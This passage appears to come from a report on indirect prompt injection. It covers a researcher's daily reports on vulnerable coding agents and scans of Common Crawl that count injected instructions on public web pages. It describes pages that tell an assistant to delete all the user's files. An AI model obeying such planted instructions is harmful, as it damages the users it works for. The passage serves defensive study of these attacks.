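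The problem affects tools from several companies. In August 2025, Rehberger set out to publish one report a day on vulnerable AI tools. By the middle of the month, the reports had covered ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, Devin, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules (Willison, 2025, *The Summer of Johann*).

These cases show that a product could fail on the day somebody tested it. They don't show how likely an ordinary user is to be harmed, because nobody outside the companies knows how often agents read hostile text and carried on with their task. Published cases also overrepresent failures, because a researcher who spends a week attacking an agent without success has little to report.

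### Injections on the public web

Counting the injections already on the web can help show how often agents might encounter them. Google searched for them in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The search covered blogs, forums and comment sections, but not social media. The researchers looked for known patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms, according to SecurityWeek.

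Google found that malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying that most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners, who had not used the advanced methods in recent research. Some pages contained instructions for an assistant to delete all the files on the user's machine, but Google thought these were too simple to be likely to work.

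At the same pace, the number would triple in a year, but a rise over a single winter is a weak basis for a forecast. For now, the typical injection on the public web resembles the static attacks in laboratory tests more than the adaptive ones. A defence that stops copied attacks would protect against most of what Google found, if it also worked on pages of ordinary length.

The search method may partly explain that pattern, because searching for known injections finds attackers who copy them. The blog trackr.live describes another scan of Common Crawl, which started from 3,963 known phrases and their variants. Its researchers call their count a lower bound because they could have missed disguised or non-English injections. Both scans would probably have missed the harmless-looking workplace notes that evaded the detectors in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

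A scan also doesn't measure how often agents read the pages it counts. An injection on an abandoned blog may never reach a model, while one in a busy forum could reach thousands. Neither scan could search email, shared company files or sites that require a login, where an attacker targeting a particular victim has the most reason to plant an injection.
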